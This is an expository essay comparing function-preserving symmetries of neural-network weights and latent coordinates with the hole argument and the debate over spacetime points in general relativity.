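# The hole argument and the reality of learned representations in AI models

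## Latent coordinates and the changes that leave a network's behaviour the same

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a long list of numbers. Researchers who study trained networks interpret these lists. They report, for example, that one direction in the space of these lists stands for the sentiment of a sentence, or that the lists for two words lie close together. All such reports face the difficulty that many different sets of internal numbers produce exactly the same behaviour.

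In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, one can shift every field to different points of spacetime and get a description that no observation can distinguish from the original. Einstein encountered this freedom in 1913, while still developing the theory. Since the 1980s, philosophers have debated, under the name of the hole argument, whether spacetime points have any identity apart from the fields on them. Neural networks raise a similar question. If someone can change a network's internal numbers without changing its behaviour, which statements about those numbers describe the model, and which describe only one way of writing it down?

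### Representations, readouts and probes

A network's representation of an input x at a given layer is the vector h(x) that it computes there. These vectors lie in a latent space, and their entries are called latent coordinates. The readout is the later part of the network that turns the representation into an output. The simplest readout is linear, with output Wh for some matrix W. The final layer of an image classifier usually works this way. Each row of W gives the score, or logit, for one class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

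A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture, that researchers think the network encodes. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) follows the common view that each feature has its own direction in latent space. A representation is then roughly a weighted sum of those directions, and the weights give the strength of each feature. To find out whether a feature is present, researchers often train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the property from h. Unlike W, the probe is not part of the network. The same terms apply to world models, which are networks that encode the state of an environment in a latent vector and predict how that state changes. Their training objectives can have their own symmetries in addition to the network's.

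### Two vectors and a shear

Suppose a layer with two latent coordinates represents two inputs as h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1). With the readout W = (2, 3), the outputs are Wh₁ = 2·1 + 3·0 = 2 and Wh₂ = 2·0 + 3·1 = 3.

Let D be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), a shear that adds the second coordinate to the first. It leaves h₁ at (1, 0) and sends h₂ to (1, 1). With the old readout W, the second output would now be 5. But D⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the new readout W′ = WD⁻¹ is (2, 1). The outputs are then 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 and 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, as before. The same method preserves the output for every invertible D and every h, since (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh.

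The geometry, however, has changed. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between representations, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths; it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between h₁ and h₂ it was 0. Between Dh₁ and Dh₂ it is 1/√2, about 0.71. A researcher with the first version of the network would report two unrelated inputs, and a researcher with the second would report two fairly similar ones, although the versions agree on every output. (Had D been a rotation, the angle would have survived. Shears and unequal stretches do the damage.)

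The change of coordinates preserves some facts about the vectors. The step from h₁ to h₂ changes from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), but its readout is still 1, the difference between the outputs for h₁ and h₂.

Whether a readout matches a direction also depends on the coordinates, though this is less obvious. Suppose someone steers the network by adding the vector v = (2, 3) to its representations, the same two numbers as in W. After the shear, the vector with the same effect is Dv = (5, 3), while the readout has become (2, 1). The two arrays no longer match, though the readout of v is 13 in both versions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain that the two are different kinds of object. A feature direction is an element of the latent space, while a probe or readout is a function that takes a vector in that space and returns a number. They prove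 that in two or more dimensions no rule (apart from sending everything to zero) converts functions into directions consistently under all invertible changes, unless one adds further structure such as an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

### Groups, orbits and invariants

A symmetry here is a change of weights or latent coordinates that leaves all the network's outputs the same. Symmetries form a group. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which making two changes in succession gives another change in the set, doing nothing counts as a change, and every change has an inverse. Three groups recur below. The general linear group GL(d) contains all invertible d × d matrices. The orthogonal group O(d) contains only the rotations and reflections among them, which preserve lengths and angles. The symmetric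 group Sₙ contains the n! ways of reordering n items.

The orbit of a set of weights is every set of weights the group can turn it into, so all members of an orbit compute the same function. A quantity is invariant if it has the same value across the orbit, as Wh does in the example. It is equivariant if it changes by a fixed rule that matches the transformation, like the step from h₁ to h₂, which D multiplies. The cosine is neither, because its new value can't be calculated from its old value and D alone.

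Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024), in *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, borrowed the physics term "gauge symmetry" for such surplus. They treat the function a model computes as the observable and the redundancy in its parameters as gauge freedom. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, take inspiration from gauge theory but do not claim that transformers have gauge symmetry in the field-theoretic sense, so "gauge-like redundancy" is the safer phrase.

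Yao and colleagues turn the idea into a test. If a change of weights preserves the function but alters some quantity computed from the representations, that quantity belongs to the parameterisation and not to the function. Which quantities pass depends on the network's group of function-preserving changes, and fewer pass when the group is larger. If the group is all of GL(d), the number of independent directions that a set of vectors spans passes, but lengths and angles do not. If the group is only O(d), lengths and angles pass as well.

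Whether a change is a symmetry also depends on what counts as behaviour. Language models turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Adding the same vector to every row of the final matrix shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount. Softmax cancels this shift, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey. The change is therefore a symmetry if behaviour means the probabilities, but not if it means the logits. Zhao and colleagues also describe looser symmetries, which preserve the outputs only on some of the data or preserve only the training loss. The symmetries below hold for every possible input.

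### The same operation on trained networks

Cain applied the operation from the two-vector example to two trained networks. One was a two-layer network for Digits, a small dataset of handwritten numerals. The other was a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, which reached a test accuracy of 0.68 after five passes through the training data. For each network, Cain multiplied the hidden representations by an invertible D and the final classifier by D⁻¹, and compared the geometry before and after.

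The predictions agreed on every test input, and the logits differed only by rounding error, around 10⁻⁵. The cosine similarity between pairs of representations changed by 0.133 on average for Digits and by 0.050 for CIFAR-10. Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list, was 0.721 for Digits and 0.723 for CIFAR-10. Two lists of ten that share m members have an index of m/(20 − m), so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten. About 16% of neighbours therefore changed, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers from the index.

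How much the geometry changes depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, measures this unevenness. At κ = 1 the matrix is orthogonal and the cosines don't change. As Cain raised κ on the CIFAR-10 network, the distortion grew. At κ = 20 the mean change in cosine was about 0.08, the neighbour overlap had dropped to 0.63, and 37% of inputs had a different nearest neighbour.

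The algebra guarantees that the predictions agree perfectly, so their agreement is not a discovery. The experiment measures the size of the geometric change, which depends on the experimenter's choice of D. It gives no evidence that training would ever produce the κ = 20 version of the network. It does show that conclusions about which inputs a network groups together can change noticeably while the network's function stays the same.

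Cain examines the remedy of agreeing on a convention, such as whitening, which multiplies the representations by a matrix that makes their variance equal to one in every direction. On Digits, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and equalled one to within a few millionths afterwards. If two versions of a network differ by an invertible matrix, their whitened representations differ by at most a rotation or reflection, so their cosines agree. However, these cosines depend on the dataset used to compute the variances, and a different set of test images would give different cosines.

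### What a nonlinearity blocks

Cain inserted D between a hidden layer and the classifier, which adds a matrix to the network. Making the same change using only the existing weights would require moving D back into the layer that produced h, and a nonlinearity usually prevents this. ReLU, the most common simple nonlinearity, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If D is the shear used earlier and the vector is (1, −1), applying ReLU and then D gives (1, 0), but applying D and then ReLU gives (0, 0). Because the order matters, no adjustment of the earlier weights reproduces the effect of the inserted matrix on all inputs.

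Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices applied before a nonlinearity can be replaced by a matrix applied after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix can. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, only permutations can, which reorder the units. ReLU allows permutations combined with positive rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. One can triple all the weights coming into a unit, divide the weights leaving it by three, and compute the same function. Tanh units allow sign changes instead of rescaling, as Zhao and colleagues record. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list only permutations.

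Godfrey and colleagues also tested the difference on a five-layer convolutional network with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights and biases just before a ReLU, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network recovered with a small loss of accuracy when the transformation was a random permutation with positive rescaling, which a later layer can in principle undo exactly. The loss was significantly larger for a random rotation, which no single matrix can undo after the ReLU.

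A change of basis can remain a symmetry of a network with biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, if the biases change too. In the formulas of Zhao and colleagues, for example, a change g takes the incoming weights W₁ to gW₁ and the bias b₁ to gb₁. François and Ravera name biases among the things that prevent a free change of basis, which is right for a bias that stays fixed while everything around it changes. If a linear readout with weights W has a bias, one can also add a constant vector t to every representation and subtract Wt from the bias without changing the output.

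### Changes of basis inside attention heads

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, keep a vector of d numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) and pass information between tokens through attention heads. A head has four learned matrices. Two of them turn a token's vector x into a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K x, each with d_h coordinates, fewer than d. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The third matrix turns each token's vector into a value v = W_V x. The head averages the values using the weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to d dimensions.

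The literature gives two answers to how freely the query and key matrices can change without changing the attention scores. François and Ravera say O(d_h). They apply one matrix S to both, so the score qᵀk becomes qᵀSᵀSk. This equals the old score for all queries and keys only if SᵀS is the identity, which means S is a rotation or reflection. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, say GL(d_h), because they apply S to one factor and the inverse transpose of S to the other. The score becomes qᵀSᵀS⁻ᵀk, which equals qᵀk for any invertible S.

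Both statements are true of the transformations they describe. François and Ravera explain their restriction by noting that a general S would not preserve the fixed Euclidean inner product in the head's space. But that inner product doesn't have to be preserved for queries and keys separately. The network uses queries and keys only to compute the score, so stretching one and shrinking the other to match leaves its behaviour the same. The orthogonal group is the special case in which S equals its own inverse transpose, and the full symmetry group is larger.

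Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that standard attention with generic, full-rank weight matrices has only these symmetries: an invertible matrix for each head's query-key pair, another for its value-output pair, and any reordering of the heads. Because a head only averages the values, one can mix their coordinates before the averaging and unmix them in W_O without changing the result. Reordering works because a layer adds up its heads' outputs. For a transformer with 110 million parameters, Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions, about one per cent. This fits a model with twelve layers of twelve heads and 64 dimensions per head, since 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648. On versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision and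 invalid ones produced large errors.

The gradient of the loss does not push the weights along these orbits. Sidharth SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, derives an identity showing that, for attention without position encoding, this gradient is perpendicular to the query-key orbit, and confirms it numerically to about 10⁻¹⁴. If training still ends at one particular point on the orbit, something else must explain it, for instance the initial weights or the optimiser.

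Yao and colleagues point out that the query-key change does not affect the vectors of d numbers that pass from layer to layer. It changes only the queries and keys, where it can alter every length and angle.

### Position encoding and normalisation

Many recent language models have less freedom than this because of how they encode word order. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to the input vectors. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this leaves the symmetry group unchanged, since it only shifts the input. Rotary position encoding, now the more common method, pairs up the coordinates of each query and key and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. This puts a rotation that depends on the distance between two tokens between W_Q and W_K, so the matrix S cancels with its inverse only if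 it commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both derive that, for standard rotary encoding, the matrices that commute are those that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives a smaller group, with one angle per pair and no scaling, because it considers only rotations.

Because each pair of coordinates can be scaled by its own factor, a symmetry can still change the cosines between keys, even with rotary encoding. Rotary encoding also places no restriction on the value and output matrices. Their restriction comes from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* notes that all the heads in a group must then share one change of basis.

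The vectors that pass from layer to layer make up the residual stream, so called because each layer adds its result to what is already there. Because of these additions, a change of basis at one layer has to be made at every layer. Which changes leave the network's behaviour the same then depends on normalisation, the step that keeps these vectors at a steady size. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which no rotation affects, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and most rotations would mix coordinates that have different gains. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which changes if the signs of some of them are flipped.

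The published symmetry groups differ here too. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, finds that RMSNorm models with distinct gains allow reordering the coordinates and flipping any of their signs, while LayerNorm models allow reordering and flipping all the signs at once. Theus and colleagues assign the whole orthogonal group to both kinds of model. The results differ because Theus and colleagues first multiply the gains, and for LayerNorm the subtraction of the mean, into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which no axis is special. Sweeney keeps the gains where the model file stores them. There is reason to use the orthogonal group if the model is taken to be the function it computes, but describing what "coordinate 17" does requires Sweeney's group.

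Even Sweeney's group is enough to make coordinate numbers unreliable as names across models. Coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same function. Sweeney applied random permitted relabellings to seven models, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the logits changed by at most 0.00013. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed them by 105.8.

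The groups differ enormously in size. The table lists continuous degrees of freedom and the number of discrete rearrangements separately, for a head of 64 dimensions, a layer of n units and a residual stream of d coordinates.

| Component | Permitted change | Continuous dimensions | Discrete rearrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer before a linear readout | any invertible matrix | n² | – |
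| ReLU units | reorder, rescale by positive factors | n | n! |
| GELU or sigmoid units | reorder | 0 | n! |
| Query-key pair, no rotary encoding | any invertible matrix, inverse on the other factor | 4,096 | – |
| Query-key pair, one orthogonal matrix on both | rotate or reflect | 2,016 | – |
| Query-key pair, rotary encoding | rotate and scale each coordinate pair | 64 | – |
| Value-output pair | any invertible matrix, inverse on the other factor | 4,096 | – |
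| Residual stream, LayerNorm, gains in place | reorder, flip all signs together | 0 | 2·d! |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, distinct gains in place | reorder, flip any signs | 0 | 2ᵈ·d! |

Separately trained networks seem to differ partly in these ways. Permutations alone had often failed to align such networks, but Theus and colleagues used the richer symmetries to align pairs of vision transformers and GPT-2 models trained from different starting points. They could then move in a straight line between the two sets of weights with little or no rise in error.

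Such a list is complete for some networks but not for others. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, reordering and sign flips account for every case in which two settings of the weights compute the same function. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. For example, a single unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments that found such cases to be rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

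## The hole argument and the point-coincidence argument

The hole argument shows what follows if shifting all the fields of general relativity to different spacetime points makes a real but unobservable difference.

### Spacetime as a manifold with fields

A model of general relativity has two parts. The first is a manifold, a set of points that stand for events, where an event is one place at one moment. Four numbers are enough to label each event in any small region. The manifold determines which events are neighbours, but not how far apart they are or which comes first.

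The second part consists of fields, which have a value at each point. The metric field g gives the distances and elapsed times between events very close together, and adding these up along a curve gives the curve's length or duration. Other fields represent matter. Physicists often write the model as (M, g, T), where M is the manifold and T describes the energy and momentum of matter. The metric also represents the gravitational field, so it is hard to say whether it belongs to spacetime or to its contents.

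A diffeomorphism is a smooth one-to-one map of the manifold onto itself whose inverse is also smooth. Halvorson and Manchak (2021) point out in *Closing the Hole Argument* that such a map of the plane can turn a circle into an ellipse but can't turn the parabola y = x² into the bent line y = |x|, because the bend is not smooth.

A diffeomorphism d can drag the fields to new points. Gomes and Butterfield (2023) give an example in *The Hole Argument and Beyond*. Suppose d sends the point p to the point q, and the curvature at p is 5. In the new model, the curvature at q is 5, and p has the curvature of whichever point d sends to p, say 7. The new model has the same field values as the old one, but at different points.

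### A world of four points

A toy theory with four points, p, q, r and s, shows why this matters. Two fields, g and φ, each have a value at every point. The first law is that φ is twice g at every point. The second is that g takes each of the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at exactly one point. Neither law refers to a point by name.

| Point | Model A: g and φ | Model B: g and φ |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
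| q | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| r | 5 and 10 | 7 and 14 |
| s | 7 and 14 | 5 and 10 |

Swapping r and s, and dragging both fields along, turns model A into model B. Both models obey the laws. (Dragging g alone would put 7 next to 10 and break the first law.)

Let the hole consist of the points r and s. Someone who knows the laws and all the values at p and q can work out that one point in the hole has the values 5 and 10 and the other has 7 and 14, but not which of the two is r. Measuring inside the hole would not help, because an instrument can respond to g and φ but not to the name of a point.

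If there is a fact about which point is r, then A and B describe two different worlds, and the laws don't determine which is actual. Otherwise, A and B describe the same world in two ways, and the laws leave nothing undetermined.

### The argument and its two charges

The full argument replaces the swap with a diffeomorphism and the toy laws with Einstein's field equations. These equations are generally covariant. In the passive sense, this means that if they hold in one coordinate system, they hold in every other system related to it by a smooth transformation. The hole argument uses the active sense, which means that if (M, g, T) satisfies the equations, so does every model obtained by dragging all its fields along a diffeomorphism.

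The next step is to choose a region H, the hole. Pooley's survey *The Hole Argument* (2020) defines a hole diffeomorphism as one that leaves every point outside H where it is and moves points inside H, with a smooth transition between the two. Applying it to one solution of the equations produces another. The two solutions agree on every field at every point outside the hole but differ inside it. For example, a galaxy may pass through an event E inside the hole in the first solution but miss E in the second.

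Besides this mathematics, the argument needs the premise that the two solutions represent different physical possibilities, which Gomes and Butterfield label (*Distinct*). If that is true, the laws and the complete state of the world outside H do not determine what happens inside H. The hole can be as small as one likes. Gomes and Butterfield note that a smaller hole makes the failure of determinism worse, because even more information about the rest of the world is still not enough to determine what happens inside the hole.

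John Norton, Oliver Pooley and James Read argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999, revised 2023) that anyone who accepts this premise faces two problems. One is that no observation could reveal the supposed difference. In a drawing of the second solution, the galaxy seems to swerve towards one of its neighbours. But the metric has moved with the galaxy, so distances in that part of the drawing are stretched, much as they are between two map projections of the Earth. The galaxy is still midway between its neighbours, and if it was not accelerating in the first solution, it is not accelerating in the second. Distances along curves, times along worldlines and accelerations are all invariants, and everything observable reduces to invariants.

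The other charge is that the laws do not fix which possibility comes about. Pooley and Read (2021), in *On the Mathematics and Metaphysics of the Hole Argument*, call the first charge underdetermination and the second indeterminism, and they show that one can arise without the other. Indeterminism requires only that the two solutions agree outside the hole and represent different possibilities inside it, whether or not they are observationally alike.

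Tim Maudlin gave a good answer to the charge of underdetermination in a debate about Newton's absolute space. Suppose all matter could have been three metres further north, with everything else the same. People still know that their desk is here and not three metres north of here, because "here" refers to the place where it actually is. Similarly, we can choose one of the two solutions to represent the actual world, and then know that the other does not. Pooley and Read are sympathetic to this answer, but point out that it doesn't address indeterminism. Even if people can stipulate which future is theirs, the past and the laws did not determine which one it would be.

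Indeterminism alone is no reason to reject a theory. Quantum mechanics is indeterministic on its standard interpretation, as are some systems in classical physics. John Earman and Norton, who gave the argument its modern form in 1987, objected to the source of the indeterminism. If determinism fails, they wrote, "it should fail for a reason of physics", but here it fails because of a philosophical view about points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Hole Argument* explain that this objection assumes that a physical theory should not contain hidden properties that neither observation nor the laws can fix. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept every other step and still believe in the points.

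### From Einstein to Earman and Norton

Einstein devised the argument in 1913 for a different purpose. He and Marcel Grossmann had just published a draft theory of gravity whose equations were not generally covariant. He had wanted generally covariant equations and had considered essentially the ones he adopted later, but he could not see how they would reduce to Newton's theory when gravity is weak. The hole argument seemed to show that giving up general covariance was no loss, because any generally covariant theory would violate determinism.

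Einstein's hole was a region without matter, and he asked whether the matter and the metric outside it determined the metric inside. He worked with coordinates instead of maps between points. As *The Hole Argument for Covariant Theories* explains, he began by writing the same gravitational field as the metric G(x) in one coordinate system and G′(x′) in another. Putting the original coordinates x into the function G′ gives G′(x), a second solution in the first coordinate system. Einstein assumed that G(x) and G′(x) were different gravitational fields. David Hilbert, who was working on the same problem, also believed for a time that the argument ruled out covariant theories.

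Einstein completed general relativity with generally covariant equations in November 1915, and published his answer to the hole argument in a review the next year. For decades, people regarded the hole argument as a trivial mistake. The historian and physicist John Stachel showed in 1980 that it was not trivial, and Earman and Norton then used it to argue against substantivalism, the view that spacetime exists in its own right. They kept general covariance, which Einstein had at first given up to save determinism, and gave up the independent existence of spacetime points instead.

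### Physical content as coincidence

Einstein answered that a theory's physical content consists entirely of coincidences, meaning things that occur together. Stachel named this the point-coincidence argument. In a theory of particles, the coincidences are the meetings of worldlines. A diffeomorphism can move a meeting to another point of the manifold, but it can't undo the meeting or create a new one. Two models related by a diffeomorphism therefore have the same physical content.

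In a theory of fields, the coincidences are pairs of values. In the four-point world they are (1, 2), (3, 6), (5, 10) and (7, 14), and this list is the same for models A and B. The laws and the values at p and q determine the rest of the list, so the theory is deterministic about the coincidences.

Earman and Norton called the resulting principle Leibniz equivalence. Under this principle, two distributions of fields represent the same physical system if a smooth transformation relates them. The name refers to Leibniz's dispute with Samuel Clarke, who defended Newton's view of space. Leibniz thought nothing would be different if God had swapped East and West, since all the relations between bodies would be the same.

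Berghofer, François and Ravera (2026), in *What Price Fiber Bundle Substantivalism?*, conclude from Einstein's answer that the points of the manifold are not physical, and that solutions related by diffeomorphisms all represent the same physical solution. They compare the manifold to scaffolding, which helps physicists set up a description of the fields but is not part of what they describe. The physical content consists of the relations among the fields and, in a region without matter, the relations among parts of the gravitational field.

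We can still refer to particular places. Gomes and Butterfield explain that in a spacetime without symmetries, certain quantities calculated from the curvature have a different combination of values at every point, so each combination can serve as a name for its point. In the toy world, "φ is 10 where g is 5" is true in both models, while "φ is 10 at r" is true only in A.

The equations alone do not establish Einstein's answer, because they don't imply that coincidences are all there is. Someone who believes in a further fact about which point is r will agree that A and B share the same list of coincidences, but will hold that the list is incomplete.

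### What a spacetime point might be

Manifold substantivalists believe that the manifold represents spacetime and that its points are objects with properties. So if r and s are two points, r having the value 5 and s the value 7 is a different possibility from the reverse. Earman and Norton thought that a substantivalist had to identify spacetime with the manifold without the metric, because the metric carries energy and momentum as matter does. Maudlin and others disagree, because a manifold without a metric has no distances, durations, past or future.

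A manifold substantivalist can accept that general relativity is indeterministic. The laws fix the pattern of properties and leave open only which objects have which properties, so the indeterminism does not affect any prediction. Gomes and Butterfield consider this position tenable. It requires a second definition of determinism, one that general relativity satisfies, to account for the sense in which physicists can predict the future from initial data.

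Relationalists deny that spacetime exists independently of the things in it, but they can still accept that it exists. Berghofer and colleagues compare spacetime, on this view, to the temperature of a gas, which is real but depends on something more basic. Relationalists accept Leibniz equivalence, and some philosophers have looked for a mathematical formalism that gives each physical situation a single description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this can succeed. One proposal replaced manifolds with algebraic structures, but these also come in distinct versions with the same physical meaning, so the hole argument arises again.

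Maudlin himself defends metric essentialism, the view that a spacetime point has its metrical properties and relations essentially, just as Socrates is essentially human. If r actually has the value 5, then nothing with the value 7 could be r. Model B, read as a description of these same points, therefore describes an impossible situation. That leaves only one possible way to fill the hole, so the argument no longer threatens determinism.

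The view has trouble with spacetimes whose geometry differs from ours. It seems true that if the Sun had twice its mass, the spacetime around it would be more curved. But if the points near the Sun have their actual metrical relations essentially, they could not have existed in that more curved spacetime. Gomes and Butterfield add that essentialism does not specify which of the many solutions in a class has points with the right properties, since all of them seem equally possible before one chooses.

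Sophisticated substantivalists also believe that points are real, but they deny that rearranging the fields over the points would yield a new possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Maudlin's essentialism as one version of this view, while Gomes and Butterfield treat it separately. Philosophers call a difference *haecceitistic* if it concerns only which individual plays which role. According to the most popular version of sophisticated substantivalism, there are no such differences between possible worlds. On this view, the points exist, but there is no fact beyond their properties and relations about which point in one world is r in another.

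One way to develop this is to identify points by their properties. The point that model B labels s, which has the values 5 and 10, is then really r. Gomes and Butterfield object that this fails for symmetric spacetimes. Suppose that r and s both had the values 5 and 10, so that swapping them left the model unchanged. The rule would then make s the same point as r, although they are two points. In a perfectly uniform spacetime, it would reduce all the points to one.

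Gomes and Butterfield prefer the philosopher David Lewis's counterpart theory. According to Lewis, nothing in one possible world is identical to anything in another, but things have counterparts, which resemble them closely enough in relevant ways. A point can have two equally good counterparts, so symmetric spacetimes cause no contradiction. Since no point exists in two worlds, two worlds can't differ in how the fields are distributed over the same points.

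This answers the hole argument, but only for those who accept a general theory of possibility. Shamik Dasgupta has also argued that sophisticated substantivalism is obscure, because it is hard to say what it means for points to be individual things if all the facts about them concern the pattern of their properties. Sophisticated substantivalism is close to the view of Berghofer and colleagues, who are willing to call the gravitational field a kind of substance as long as it is understood through its relations to the other fields.

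### Can mathematics dissolve the argument?

In *Regarding the "Hole Argument"*, Weatherall (2014) tried to avoid these questions by arguing that the hole argument misuses mathematics. He starts with the integers under ordinary addition, where the identity element is 0 because adding 0 changes nothing. If we relabel every integer n as n + 1 and define the new sum of n and m as n + m − 1, the identity element becomes 1. The two groups have the same structure and contain the same numbers, so it might seem unclear whether 0 or 1 is the identity of the group of integers.

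Weatherall says the puzzle comes from mixing up two ways of comparing the systems. The map that sends n to n + 1 shows that they have the same structure, and it sends the old identity to the new one, so under this map they agree about the identity. Under the map that sends every number to itself, they disagree about the identity, but this map does not preserve the structure of addition, so by this comparison the systems are not equivalent.

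Weatherall finds the same mistake in the hole argument. The two solutions are equivalent under the diffeomorphism that relates them, which matches their metrics everywhere. Their metrics differ if one compares each point with itself, but that comparison, the identity map, does not preserve the metric. In his view, one cannot use the diffeomorphism to show that the solutions are equivalent and the identity map to show that they differ. He assumes that when physicists use a kind of mathematical object, they should by default adopt mathematicians' standard of sameness for it, and that isomorphic models, those with the same mathematical structure, can represent the same situations equally well.

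Pooley and Read reply with an example about identical twins. Alice stands on the left in a red hat, and Barbara stands on the right in a blue one. Then they swap both places and hats. An onlooker can't tell the two situations apart, yet they are different, because Barbara now wears the red hat. These two claims are consistent. The scenes are indistinguishable because a perfect match exists between them, however one then compares them.

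The story shows that Weatherall's two comparisons are compatible, but not that spacetime points are like twins, who are different people whatever they wear. Sophisticated substantivalists would deny that points are like this. Pooley and Read make two further points that do not depend on the story. First, the charge of indeterminism uses only the comparison of each point with itself. The two maps are the same outside the hole, so the charge cannot confuse them there. Second, even if the two models can represent the same situations equally well, one can choose the first to represent one world and then use the second to represent another. Forbidding this would not prevent indeterminism. If there really are several worlds that differ only in which point has which properties, a theory that does not distinguish between them allows all of them and is therefore indeterministic.

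Roberts (2014), in *Disregarding the 'Hole Argument'*, objects that Weatherall's rule would severely limit how people use mathematics, since they are normally free to decide what their models represent. Gomes and Butterfield add that mathematicians compare points in other ways. To calculate a Lie derivative, which measures how a field changes along a flow, they drag the field a short way along the flow and compare the result with the original field at the same point. If points were identified by their field values, the difference would always be zero. Physicists need nonzero differences, for instance to describe bodies that stretch and bend. Weatherall does allow two metrics on one manifold, as long as one does not also treat them as equivalent, so the example is evidence against the stronger claim that isomorphism is the only legitimate way to match points.

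Halvorson and Manchak think that Weatherall is right, and that people find the hole argument convincing because they confuse two mathematical claims. One is that distinct models can have the same structure, which is true but trivial. The other is that a map could preserve all the structure of a spacetime while moving only points inside a hole, which is false but would threaten determinism if it were true. They use a theorem, stated in Read's *Review of “Closing the Hole Argument”*, that if two isometries (maps that preserve the metric) between the same two spacetimes agree on some open region, however small, they agree everywhere. So a map that preserves the metric and moves no points outside the hole can't move any points inside it either.

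Berghofer and colleagues reply that this theorem concerns maps from a spacetime to itself that leave its metric unchanged, whereas a hole diffeomorphism produces a new metric on the same manifold. In the toy world, swapping r and s turns model A, which has 5 at one and 7 at the other, into B. The swap is therefore not a symmetry of A, and showing that A has no symmetries does not rule out B.

Later work has reduced the theorem's role. In *The Hole Argument and Determinism(s)*, Dewar (2025) argues that the property it establishes is closely related to some kinds of determinism but is not itself one. *The Hole Argument without the notion of isomorphism* (2024) restates the argument using only the fact that diffeomorphisms preserve the equations, so the criticism does not apply. Read reports that he and Manchak have since agreed that, for spacetimes with symmetries, whether Weatherall's reply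 needs the theorem depends on how one defines determinism. Read still considers the formalist view a minority position whose defenders have yet to argue for its main assumption.

According to Berghofer and colleagues, Weatherall's conclusion is a reasonable interpretation of the mathematics but does not follow from it. They suggest that he has in effect given the point-coincidence argument in reverse. They accept the hole argument and avoid its consequences by using the dressing field method to rewrite the theory in terms of invariant fields. The formalists establish that one can accept the mathematics of general relativity without believing in two possibilities, but whether there are two still depends on what spacetime points are.

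### A template for gauge freedom

The same pattern appears in other theories. A gauge freedom exists when mathematically different descriptions represent the same physical situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument as a Template for Analyzing Gauge Freedoms* uses the two charges to look for such freedoms. A change in the description may be a gauge transformation if it makes no observable difference and if the laws don't determine which description holds, even given extensive information on which the descriptions agree.

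The entry's main example is Newtonian gravity. The gravitational potential at a distance r from a mass M is U = −GM/r, where G is the gravitational constant. With GM = 12, the potential is −2 at distance 6, −3 at distance 4 and −4 at distance 3. The force on a body depends only on how U differs between neighbouring places, so adding the same number to U everywhere changes no force, even if that number varies over time. Suppose the number is 0 until time 0, rises to 2 at time 1 and is back to 0 from time 2. At time 1 the three potentials are then 0, −1 and −2, but every body moves as it would have without the addition. Newton's theory also allows both histories of the potential, although they are the same before time 0 and after time 2. By both tests, the absolute level of the potential is not physical.

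In this example the "hole" is all of space for a short time. In electromagnetism, as in general relativity, it can be a small region of space and time. Physicists calculate the electric and magnetic fields from two potentials, and one can change these potentials within such a region without changing either field anywhere.

The tests are indicators, not proofs. They also involve physical judgements, about what counts as observable and what the laws are. Norton, Pooley and Read argue that mathematics alone can't identify a gauge freedom. They point out that any flat plane in three-dimensional space can be moved exactly onto any other parallel to it. If a perfect match were enough to show that two things are physically the same, all these planes would be one plane, and space would lose a dimension. (They acknowledge that this lesson depends on the failure of the formalist replies.)

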